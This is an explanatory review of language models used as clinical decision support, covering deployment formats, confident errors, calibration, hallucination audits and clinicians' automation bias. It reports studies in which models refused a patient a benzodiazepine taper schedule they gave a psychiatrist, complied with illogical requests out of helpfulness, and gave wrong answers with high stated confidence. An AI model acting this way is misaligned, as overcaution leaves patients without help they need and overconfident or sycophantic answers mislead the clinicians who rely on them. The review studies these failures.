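# Language models as clinical decision support: confident errors and testing in the format of use

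## What is a language model doing when it supports a clinical decision?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. In the 1970s, researchers built expert systems such as MYCIN, which applied hand-written rules to a patient's findings (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, 2026). Today such software mostly runs inside the electronic health record, which holds a patient's notes, results and prescriptions.

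A US government page, eCQI Resource Center's *CDS*, defines clinical decision support broadly. It includes alerts and reminders, standard sets of orders for a condition, summaries of patient data, documentation templates, diagnostic suggestions and reference material. Errors in summaries matter too, because a doctor who reads a chart summary with one drug missing can make as serious a mistake as one who reads a wrong diagnosis.

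Clinicians now also ask large language models their questions. Developers train these programs on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, and the programs answer questions in the same way, by predicting the reply one piece at a time. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind.

### Fixed rules and generated prose

*Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* reports that most decision support in use is still a set of rules that trigger alerts. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the mechanism as a list of IF-THEN statements. The software fetches the relevant data, tests the condition and produces the output someone wrote for it. For example, if the patient takes drug A and the doctor orders drug B, the software displays a warning about the two drugs.

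*Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* gives an example from an emergency department, where a line of warning text appears before the doctor confirms a prescription. The triggers include allergies, doses, pregnancy and drug interactions. When the hospital switched to a cheaper commercial drug database, it lost the warnings about duplicate drugs and about drugs that conflict with a disease. This was a real gap, but anybody could identify it by looking up which warnings the new database lacked.

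Rules also produce so many irrelevant warnings that clinicians start to dismiss all of them, a problem known as alert fatigue. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* cites three studies in which clinicians overrode as many as 53.6%, 87.6% and 93% of alerts. Some of those overrides were surely correct, but a warning that clinicians nearly always override protects few patients.

A doctor can type anything into a language model, and the model composes new prose each time instead of using a list of triggers and a stock of messages. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) identifies three differences from older decision support. First, the same question can produce different answers on different attempts, and the clinician's framing affects the answer. Second, the wording is usually confident even when the model's internal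 certainty is low. (A model's calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.) Third, the conversation is private and may replace one with a colleague who would have objected. The paper argues a perspective and does not report an experiment, but the first two differences follow fairly directly from how the software generates text.

A rule-based system typically fails by missing a problem or raising a needless alert. A language model can fail in these ways too, but it can also produce a well-written paragraph that is wrong. One form of this error is hallucination, in which the model generates a factual claim that neither the patient's record nor any source supports.

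### One patient, four formats

Knowing only that a doctor used a language model leaves out most of what is needed to judge the risk. One also needs to know the deployment format, which consists of the input the system receives, the output it returns, when that output appears, and the user who reads it and can respond. An earlier version of this idea is the "Five Rights" of decision support, which the eCQI Resource Center lists as the right information, people, format, channel and time. The Five Rights cover what reaches the clinician, but with a language model the input that reaches the software is just as important.

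In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two hours of pressure in her chest. A nurse triages her, which means assigning a level of urgency, from immediate treatment to care that can wait. Assigning too low a level would be under-triage, and assigning too high a level would be over-triage. She takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat, and bisoprolol for her blood pressure. She also takes sildenafil, which a lung clinic at another hospital prescribed for high pressure in the arteries of her lungs, but only that clinic's letter mentions it. The sildenafil matters because doctors often give nitroglycerin for chest pain, and the two drugs together can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

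Suppose first that the doctor opens a chatbot on her phone. She types the woman's age, the symptom, the irregular heartbeat and the apixaban, and asks what to do. The model receives only those words. It may well suggest nitroglycerin, which could be reasonable advice for the patient she described. She can ask a follow-up question, but she can't find the mistake without the one fact she didn't have when she typed. Few people enter every data point, including laboratory results and imaging, during a busy shift, though one of the doctors and trainees CNN interviewed said that chatbots give the most accurate list of possible diagnoses when she does.

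The doctor's prompt resembles a vignette, the short written patient case that researchers use to test models. But the person writing a vignette normally knows the answer and includes the facts that lead to it, while the doctor at the bedside chooses the facts before she knows which of them matter.

She could instead use a literature tool such as OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that answers from medical publications and links to them. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first looks up documents and the model then writes its answer from them. The doctor asks a general question, such as how to treat suspected heart attack in someone on a blood thinner. One reason to keep it general is that guides such as Mount Sinai's *OpenEvidence as Learning Tool* tell users to leave identifiable patient information out of their prompts. The answer may say that nitroglycerin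 is unsafe with sildenafil, and she can confirm this in the cited guideline, but no citation will show her that this patient takes sildenafil.

When a doctor clicks a button inside the patient record and asks a language model to review her plan, the software supplies the chart along with her question. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant of roughly this type at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The clinician opens a chat window from within the record. Before the question reaches the model, the software adds the date, the clinician's role, and the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations, with a recording date for each clinical item. It then adds up to 20 of the hospital's own documents, within a limit of 50,000 characters.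 It takes only discharge letters, consultation reports and imaging reports from the regional network that Brussels hospitals use to exchange files, and only the ten most recent of these.

The lung clinic's letter would reach the model if it were among those ten and the doctor had left the regional network switched on as a source. The assistant would then have a fair chance of catching the sildenafil, which neither the chatbot nor the literature tool could do. If there were eleven newer reports, the letter would be left out and the answer would read just as smoothly. Every answer lists the documents behind it, and the doctor can open them from inside the record to check what the model used. The list is much less helpful for spotting what the model never received, since she would have to notice that a letter is missing. Physicians at Saint-Luc had this problem when a summary left out pathology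 results because the software had not indexed them correctly.

In the last format, the doctor asks no question. The software runs in the background, passes the record to a language model as she works, and shows a warning when she orders nitroglycerin. AI Consult, a tool in Kenyan primary care clinics, works this way. A conventional rule would probably miss the danger here, because rules test structured fields and the sildenafil appears only in a letter. A model that received the letter could detect it, which is a good reason to try this format. But the doctor may have little more than a short message to go on, and she has not had to put the case into words herself. Hunton and colleagues suspect that this passive delivery cuts short the thinking a clinician has to do to type a question, but they do not measure this effect. The absence of a warning is even harder to interpret, because the doctor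 cannot tell whether the software checked the sildenafil and found no problem or never had the letter.

The clinician's risk in all four cases is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it, even against one's own correct judgement. Rahdari and colleagues offer some early evidence on whether the format changes that tendency. They watched 12 clinicians think aloud through complex vignettes. In free chat, the clinicians gave the model plenty of context, then skimmed its answer for a single confirming detail before moving on. They read more critically when the researchers showed them the reasoning as a visual layout, or when the model played a specialist who required a formal clinical note. A study of 12 people can show that such a pattern exists, but not how large it is. To measure its size, researchers run a reader study, in which clinicians judge prepared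 cases with and without the system.

### Who uses these tools, and for what

The largest recent survey is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. It found that 72% have at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's summary puts current professional use at over 80%, but the 81% in the detailed results is the share who report "any awareness or use". The most common use is summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 figure. Chart-summarising software is available to 28% of physicians, and 17% use AI for help with diagnosis. The survey covers AI in general, so not all of these tools are language models.

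OpenEvidence claims a much higher figure than the survey's 39%. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, citing NBC News, reports that about 65% of US doctors used the tool in April 2026, across almost 27 million patient encounters. The NBC text, reproduced in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, shows that the company supplied these numbers. Rapid growth between February and April may explain part of the gap, and a doctor who tried the tool once in a month might not tell a surveyor that it is part of her practice. The survey is probably the better guide to habitual use, though it relies on physicians' own reports.

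Respondents to smaller European surveys used general-purpose chatbots much more than specialised software. In a British survey of rheumatology professionals, *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology*, 23% used AI every day in clinical practice and 39% never did. ChatGPT was used by 45% of respondents and dedicated AI decision-support systems by 2%. All 25 cancer doctors who answered a survey in Luxembourg, *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, had used a language model, but only five had used one for clinical decisions.

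Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. Eight used AI daily, mostly on their own devices and without paying for it. The most common use was generating possible diagnoses in unclear cases, followed by questions about drugs. Nine described asking the model to confirm a view they had already formed, and one of them said that in a hospital you would simply call the senior physician. Another said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." However, three of the 17 recalled cases in which an answer had come close to strongly swaying them. Most of the doctors had encountered hallucinations, and one pointed out that you need some knowledge to notice a wrong answer.

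In hospitals, clinicians tend to use language models for paperwork and lookup. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month trial in one division of the Mayo Clinic. Clinicians typed about two prompts per workday, and their use moved from clinical reasoning and administration towards documentation, summaries and research. The evidence for this shift is only suggestive, because the first survey had 20 responses and the second had 17.

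The Brussels assistant was studied on a much larger scale. It began with a month-long clinical pilot, the first limited use in which a system's output can affect the care of real patients. Of the 28 senior physicians with access, 18 used the assistant daily and five gave up after trying it. The hospital then opened it to all physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it between 8 May and 13 October 2025. Griot and colleagues sorted these by purpose and found that 36.8% sought a specific piece of information, 26.5% asked for a summary, 20.7% drafted notes, and 11.0% asked for clinical decision support in the narrow sense of help with a judgement. This last group included 1,643 conversations, or about ten a day across the hospital.

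Griot and colleagues conclude that clinicians use the assistant to find and condense information and do not hand over their diagnostic reasoning to it. That seems right as a description of what people ask for first. But a language model categorized each conversation using only its title and opening message, so a chat that began as a lookup and ended in a treatment question counts as a lookup. The categories are also hard to separate, because a request for information can inform a treatment decision. During the pilot, geriatricians asked the assistant for the items of a score that estimates bleeding risk in patients on blood thinners. It found the raw data correctly but misinterpreted the score's definition of bleeding, so the information going into a treatment decision contained an error.

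It is unknown how often this happens at Saint-Luc, because the study did not measure patient outcomes and relied on users to report faults. Physicians in the pilot rated 47 of 815 answers and flagged one hallucination, a statement that the team was considering palliative care for a patient. Nothing in the record supported the statement, but the attending physician noted that it was true and that the team had not yet written it down. After the hospital-wide launch, users rated fewer than 1% of answers, 90 favourably and 100 unfavourably. Griot and colleagues doubt that voluntary ratings are enough to supervise such a system, and suggest that hospitals review samples of conversations or run a second model to screen for unsafe answers.

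## Why do language models give wrong clinical answers with confidence?

Suppose the doctor in the chest-pain example reads a fluent, specific reply and gives nitroglycerin to a woman who takes sildenafil. The reply was a confident error, a wrong or dangerously incomplete answer whose wording or stated probability gives no sign of doubt. Such errors have several causes, which need different remedies. For example, better training may reduce a model's medical mistakes, but it can't supply a letter that was left out of the model's input.

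### Where the errors come from

A language model learns to produce plausible text, and most of the medical text it learns from gives an answer. Few exam questions have "insufficient information" as the correct option. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, suggest that this pushes models towards giving an answer rather than none. They took 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option 38.2% of the time, and the newer GPT-5 chose it only 19.2% of the time. Otherwise, the models nearly always picked a wrong answer.

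This test is somewhat unfair to the models. The questions still contained all their clinical facts, so "insufficient information" wasn't strictly true either. A student who couldn't find the right answer on the list might also pick the closest one. But doctors also ask questions that leave out the right answer. A doctor might ask whether a patient has a heart attack or acid reflux when the patient has a torn aorta, and the model needs to reject both options.

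Developers also train models to be helpful, and *When helpfulness backfires* describes how overemphasizing helpfulness can lead a model to comply with medical requests that make no sense. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) cites a study in which models complied with 58% to 100% of illogical prompts about equivalent drugs.

Missing facts cause a different kind of error, as in the sildenafil example. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* reports an extreme case from a study of breast tissue images. In the study's masked condition, models were right about half the time, close to random guessing. Their average confidence was still 67.6 out of 100, and it was practically the same for right and wrong answers.

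A warning in the prompt doesn't seem to help much. Tahermazandarani and colleagues added notes to their original questions saying details might be missing. With the strongest note, GPT-4o's average stated confidence fell from 90.9% to 89.5%. They interpret this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the questions were complete and the model's accuracy did not fall, so ignoring the note was reasonable. Still, the result suggests that hospitals can't rely on such a warning to make a model cautious.

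A model may also fail to find the relevant fact in the files it searches. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested the leading models of six companies on 41 questions about invented financial documents. The models could search either the relevant documents alone or a full folder with many irrelevant ones. All six did worse with the full folder. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 82.9% to 78.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 85.2% to 67.5%. Sánchez works for a company, some of his conclusions depend on how the automatic grader scores answers, and the test covered finance rather than medicine. Still, a long patient record presents a similar search problem.

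A record can also contain a false statement that the model treats as true. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested this in a study that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that the study used nine models and more than a million prompts, but the journal's own comment, which appears in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The journal's figures probably match the published paper better.

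In *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, two physicians inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The researchers also used 140 health myths from social media and 300 short cases written by physicians. The basic prompt explicitly asked the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information.

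*Medical False Statements* (Dennstädt) reports that language models accepted 46.1% of the false recommendations in discharge notes, against 8.9% of the false claims from social media. The overall figure was about 32%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Rates varied widely between models, from 10.6% for GPT-4o to over 60% for the much smaller Gemma-3-4b-it. Models specially trained on medicine did worse than general ones.

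Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes that a claim's wording affects these models more than its correctness does. The stronger evidence for this comes from prompts that changed only the framing. Adding that a senior clinician endorsed the claim raised acceptance, while adding that many people believed it lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points. The gap in acceptance between discharge notes and social media is weaker evidence because the claims themselves differed, and a myth about rectal garlic is easier to reject than bad advice about milk. Models also accepted relatively few of the falsehoods in the physicians' short cases, which used clinical language too. A hospital's summarising tool might do worse, since its users ask for a shorter letter and not for a check of its contents, but the study did not test this.

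A model can misread an abbreviation even when the record is accurate. "MS" in a note may mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. The model usually has enough context to choose correctly. If it doesn't, it may choose the most common meaning and write it out in full, and a doctor who reads only the summary won't know that the original was ambiguous. The Brussels hospital assistant made a related mistake when it misinterpreted a risk score's definition of bleeding.

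Guidance also changes after a model's training ends, and older advice may outnumber newer advice in the training text. Doctors long gave daily aspirin to many healthy older people to prevent a first heart attack, but US guidance now advises against starting it for that purpose at 60 or over. It is unclear how often models repeat such outdated advice. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models without internet access 100 questions about orthodontics and found one outdated claim in 500 answers. But their software searched for only four specific claims, so the low count is weak evidence that outdated claims are rare.

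Omissions are the hardest errors to spot, because every sentence in the answer may be correct. A model might list the right tests for a heart attack and leave out the scan that would reveal a torn aorta. Gringras suggests that safety training may cause some omissions. If training heavily penalises dangerous statements but barely penalises omissions, a model does best by withholding information.

In one of Gringras's examples, a patient has ten days of alprazolam left, can't get a new prescription for six weeks, and asks how to reduce the dose. Stopping this sedative suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus warned of the danger and suggested where to get an emergency prescription, but refused to give a schedule in all five of its graded answers. When the prompt came from a psychiatrist with a similar patient, it gave a schedule all five times. So the model could produce the information, though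 according to Gringras's own reference answer, ten days is too short for a safe full taper. His explanation remains a hypothesis. He had predicted that models with more safety training would show a larger difference between the patient and doctor versions, but the five models he could compare did not show this.

Reviewers can miss omissions too. Gringras's main automated judge gave a perfect completeness score to 477 of 551 answers in which a detailed evaluation found harmful omissions. Another language model carried out that evaluation using a physician's protocol. Two physicians who used the judge's scoring rules agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras therefore attributes the missed omissions to the rules, which treat a refusal as nearly harmless if it refers the person to help they can reach.

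### Three signals of confidence

A model's tone is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct, because these programs produce fluent, assured prose by default. Forty-five of Allaf and Ozcan's questions contained something invented, such as a type of dental bracket that does not exist. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed some doubt in 42.2% of its answers to these questions, and Llama 3.3 in 8.9%.

A user can also ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage, which looks more precise, but the model generates that number in the same way as the rest of its text. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models explained radiology reports and rated their own certainty. They gave high confidence for 88.4% of the errors in the worst category, and their ratings barely correlated with accuracy.

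The third signal is the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can read the probability of each answer letter. Tahermazandarani and colleagues did this for the questions from which they had removed the right option. Llama 3's stated confidence averaged 97%, but its internal probability for the chosen letter averaged 28%, close to the 25% expected from a model with no preference among four options.

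Internal probabilities aren't always lower than stated confidence, however. GPT-4o's averaged 88.3% on the same questions, slightly above its stated 86.3%. Internal probabilities are also harder to use outside multiple-choice tests, because the probability of a sentence depends on its phrasing as well as its truth. Some companies don't reveal them, and the researchers could not obtain them for GPT-5.

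A substitute is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* cites a study that tested this method on open-ended clinical cases. It measured the probability that a randomly chosen right answer shows more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, and found values between 0.68 and 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method is useful, but a model that never receives the sildenafil letter can give the same dangerous advice every time it is asked.

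### Measuring the gap

In a perfectly calibrated model, for every confidence level *p*,

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*.

So among all the answers with a stated confidence of 90%, nine in ten should be correct. The usual summary of how far a model departs from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each band, and averages the differences in proportion to the number of answers:

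ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in band m, and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right. All the answers are in one band, so the ECE is that band's gap, |70 − 90| = 20 percentage points, or 0.20. If the model also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right, the second band has no gap and the ECE falls to 0.10, even though the first 100 answers are as overconfident as before.

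A low ECE can also be useless to a doctor. A model that states 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a doctor find the 30 wrong answers in every hundred. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) shows this problem in practice. Rescaling all the probabilities of two overconfident models by a single number removed most of their calibration error, but using confidence to choose which answers to keep helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

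*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), the best-known early benchmark of this weakness, tested 12 models on 655 licensing-exam questions from five specialties, each phrased three ways, for a total of 1,965. The models divided 100 points of confidence among four options. On average, they were almost as confident when they were wrong (74.4%) as when they were right (76.1%). GPT-4o had one of the largest gaps between the two, at 5.4 points. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time and was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

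Newer models do better. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.060, with 88.6% accuracy. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.063 with 91.1% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5, but its ECE was 0.094. GPT-4o had the highest ECE, 0.127. Averaged across models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance alone produces some gap between confidence and accuracy, so the specialty values are probably a little high.

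Boie and colleagues say that an ECE of 0.10 means confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten. This doesn't follow, because the formula uses absolute differences and gives an underconfident model the same score as an overconfident one. A more direct measure is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly with high stated confidence. Tahermazandarani and colleagues report this share with a threshold of 80%:

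| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Confident errors | Confident errors with the right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 was only modestly more accurate than GPT-4o here, but it made about a fifth of its errors with high confidence, compared with more than four-fifths for GPT-4o. This improvement was fragile, since GPT-5's confident errors rose more than fivefold when the correct answer was removed from the options.

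Stated confidence also seems to depend on how researchers ask for it. GPT-4o was underconfident in the 2025 benchmark, with 63% average confidence and 74% accuracy, but overconfident in the table above. Both the questions and the instructions differed. Dividing 100 points among four options probably produces lower confidence scores than giving one figure for the chosen answer.

Models of late 2026 differ in calibration, or how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In a simple chart-reading quiz, Sánchez found that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and 97.1% of its answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence averaged 97.8%, but only 84.3% of its answers were right. These were not medical charts. A 2026 review, *Large language models in healthcare*, found that only a minority of medical evaluations reported calibration.

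### Why one error rate misleads

The hallucination rate in Allaf and Ozcan's audit depends heavily on what is counted as a hallucination. Under the broadest definition, 449 of the 500 answers (89.8%) contained at least one. Most of the hallucinations were citations that the researchers could not verify, and 78 answers were counted only because a request to a citation database had failed.

The researchers then sorted the errors by how a clinician might act on them. An unverifiable citation makes an answer harder to check, and an invented bracket wastes the time of anyone who tries to order it. An invented treatment protocol can alter a patient's treatment, but only 65 answers (13.0%) contained this or another error that could do so.

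The models also became much harder to rank. Their overall hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but their rates of clinically important errors ranged only from 10% to 16%, with no statistically reliable difference between any two models. The study was too small to show that the models are equally safe, but a hospital that chose the model with the fewest hallucinations would mostly be selecting for better citations.

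Even the 13% doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use, because 45 of the 100 questions contained a deliberate falsehood. Clinically important errors appeared in 26.7% of answers to those questions and 1.8% of answers to the others. The scoring rules exaggerate this difference, because an answer could count as inventing a protocol only if the question contained something invented. Allaf and Ozcan also set the severity boundaries themselves, and under other reasonable boundaries the overall hallucination rate was between 2.1 and 7.9 times the rate of important errors.

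The audit has no category for omissions, so an answer that left out an urgent referral could go unpenalized. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that counts omissions. It uses 100 cases from Stanford in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice, with details changed to protect the patients. Each case also has ten variants with altered details that should not affect the advice, for 1,100 tasks in all.

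For each case, the researchers compiled a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9, and a model made an error if it recommended a harmful action or left out a beneficial one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated its potential harm as severe. A program compared the models' free-text advice with the list, and its results agreed with physicians' results about as closely as physicians agreed with each other.

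The first version of the paper covered 31 models, and Gringras cites its finding that 76.6% of all errors were omissions. The current version focuses on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Because the earlier 76.6% was a share of all errors, the two figures don't show that omissions became more common.

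The omission figure depends partly on strict marking. The grading program often counted an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it, and many of the missing items concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well supply herself. The harm is also potential harm, assuming she treats the answer as complete. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing at all would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, and every system they tested did better than that.

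### How far newer models and retrieval help

Much of the evidence suggests that the technology is improving quickly. GPT-5 makes far fewer confident errors than GPT-4o on ordinary exam questions. In the planted-falsehood study, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. On NOHARM, the four tools that use retrieval had the lowest rates of severe error.

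Retrieval should help most with outdated guidance and gaps in medical knowledge. It can do much less about an error in the patient's own record, since a search of the hospital's files may give the model the false advice about milk as evidence. On NOHARM, every model's performance fell when the researchers changed irrelevant details of a case, though it fell less for the retrieval tools than for the general models.

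Hospitals could also have a second model check the first. Wu and colleagues found that this can reduce harm if the final reviewer is a strong model. They also found that teams of models from different companies did better than teams from a single company. The check is weaker if all the models make the same mistake. In the orthodontic audit, the five models' clinically important errors were heavily concentrated on the same questions, although the scoring rules partly explain this.

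Wu and colleagues also argue that better systems can increase risk because people trust them more and stop noticing the remaining errors. A doctor would get advice that could cause severe harm in about one case in four from the worst system on NOHARM and about one in 34 from the best. If she uses the best system, she may have stopped checking by the time it gives such advice.

This is plausible for each error, but the effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit. If doctors miss half of the worst system's severe errors, about 12 cases in 100 end with an unnoticed severe error. If they miss all of the best system's severe errors, the figure is only about three in 100. The best system would do more harm over the same cases only if doctors caught more than 88% of the worst system's severe errors.

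The sum could change if doctors used the better system for many more decisions, or if they stopped thinking of the missing tests on their own. In NOHARM's experiment with 101 physicians, those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, which is mildly encouraging, though they often left out good recommendations it had given them. The experiment compared the quality of the finished plans, so it can't show whether physicians become less watchful as errors become rarer.

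## How often do clinicians accept a wrong answer?

A doctor who reads wrong advice from software may reject it, or she may follow it because she had no better idea. Most worryingly, she may switch from a right answer to the software's wrong one. Goddard and colleagues, who reviewed studies of older decision aids in 2012, proposed measuring automation bias by counting these switches. The studies they reviewed found rates between 6% and 11%, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate, which they credit to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, that wrong advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. If clinicians working alone would err in 20 cases out of 100, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

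Some experiments found much larger effects. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

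The heart-tracing and mammogram figures count only cases in which the software was wrong. Wrong answers that clinicians accept will make up a much smaller share of all consultations, because the software is right in many of them.

### A trial with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the main randomised trial of this problem with a language model, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences led in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, and could use ordinary reference sources and consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

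Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, which contains the trial's registration, describes these as "subtle yet clinically significant" errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. The researchers shuffled the order of the cases so that participants wouldn't notice a pattern.

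For each case, participants gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the single most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The registered scoring scheme awards 18 points for the best final diagnosis and 9 for a reasonable alternative, but at most one point for each of the other items, so the overall score depends heavily on the final diagnosis.

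| | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation because they cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the 14-point overall gap implies a gap of about 28 points on the cases with errors. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may be larger still, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

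No group in the trial worked without ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show that physicians would have done better without it. The gap also combines two effects. Some physicians probably gave up a right diagnosis after reading a wrong one. Others would have been wrong on their own and only missed the help that the comparison group got from error-free advice.

It is also hard to tell how much the training helped, because all 44 physicians received it. Twenty hours of instruction was not enough to prevent the effect, but the effect might have been worse without it. The sample was small and came from one country, the patients were fictitious, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, but we can infer little from that about how doctors would respond to the errors it did make.

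Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint in which researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurological intensive care with AI advice attached. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was unsteered. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

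The last figure is less damning than it looks, because a physician could reject a bad recommendation as an ordinary mistake without suspecting tampering. The study has not been peer reviewed, and advice deliberately aimed at a harmful choice is closer to sabotage than to a typical model error. Still, a 47-point difference is hard to explain unless many of the physicians followed the advice.

### When the expert has already answered

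Researchers can count the right answers that clinicians abandon only if they know what each clinician thought before seeing the advice. Rosbach and colleagues recorded this for 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The advice came from an image-analysis program that detects cells, not a language model.

The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they estimated again with the program's estimate on the screen. In each round, they did half of the images with a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least that share of tumour cells.

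In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI support, experts moved their assessment across the 25% line to agree with the program. The change corrected an error in 29 of these and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all 560 assessments, within the range from the 2012 review.

The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, but an expert can only abandon a right answer for a wrong one when she was right and the program was wrong. The chance that she gives in to a wrong suggestion in those cases is therefore higher than 7%. If there were 140 such assessments, for example, the experts gave up the right answer in 27% of them.

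Some of the 38 reversals may also not have been caused by the program. These are rough visual estimates, and someone who answers 24% might answer 27% two weeks later without any help. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, so the size of this variation is unknown. This variation would have affected the 29 helpful changes too.

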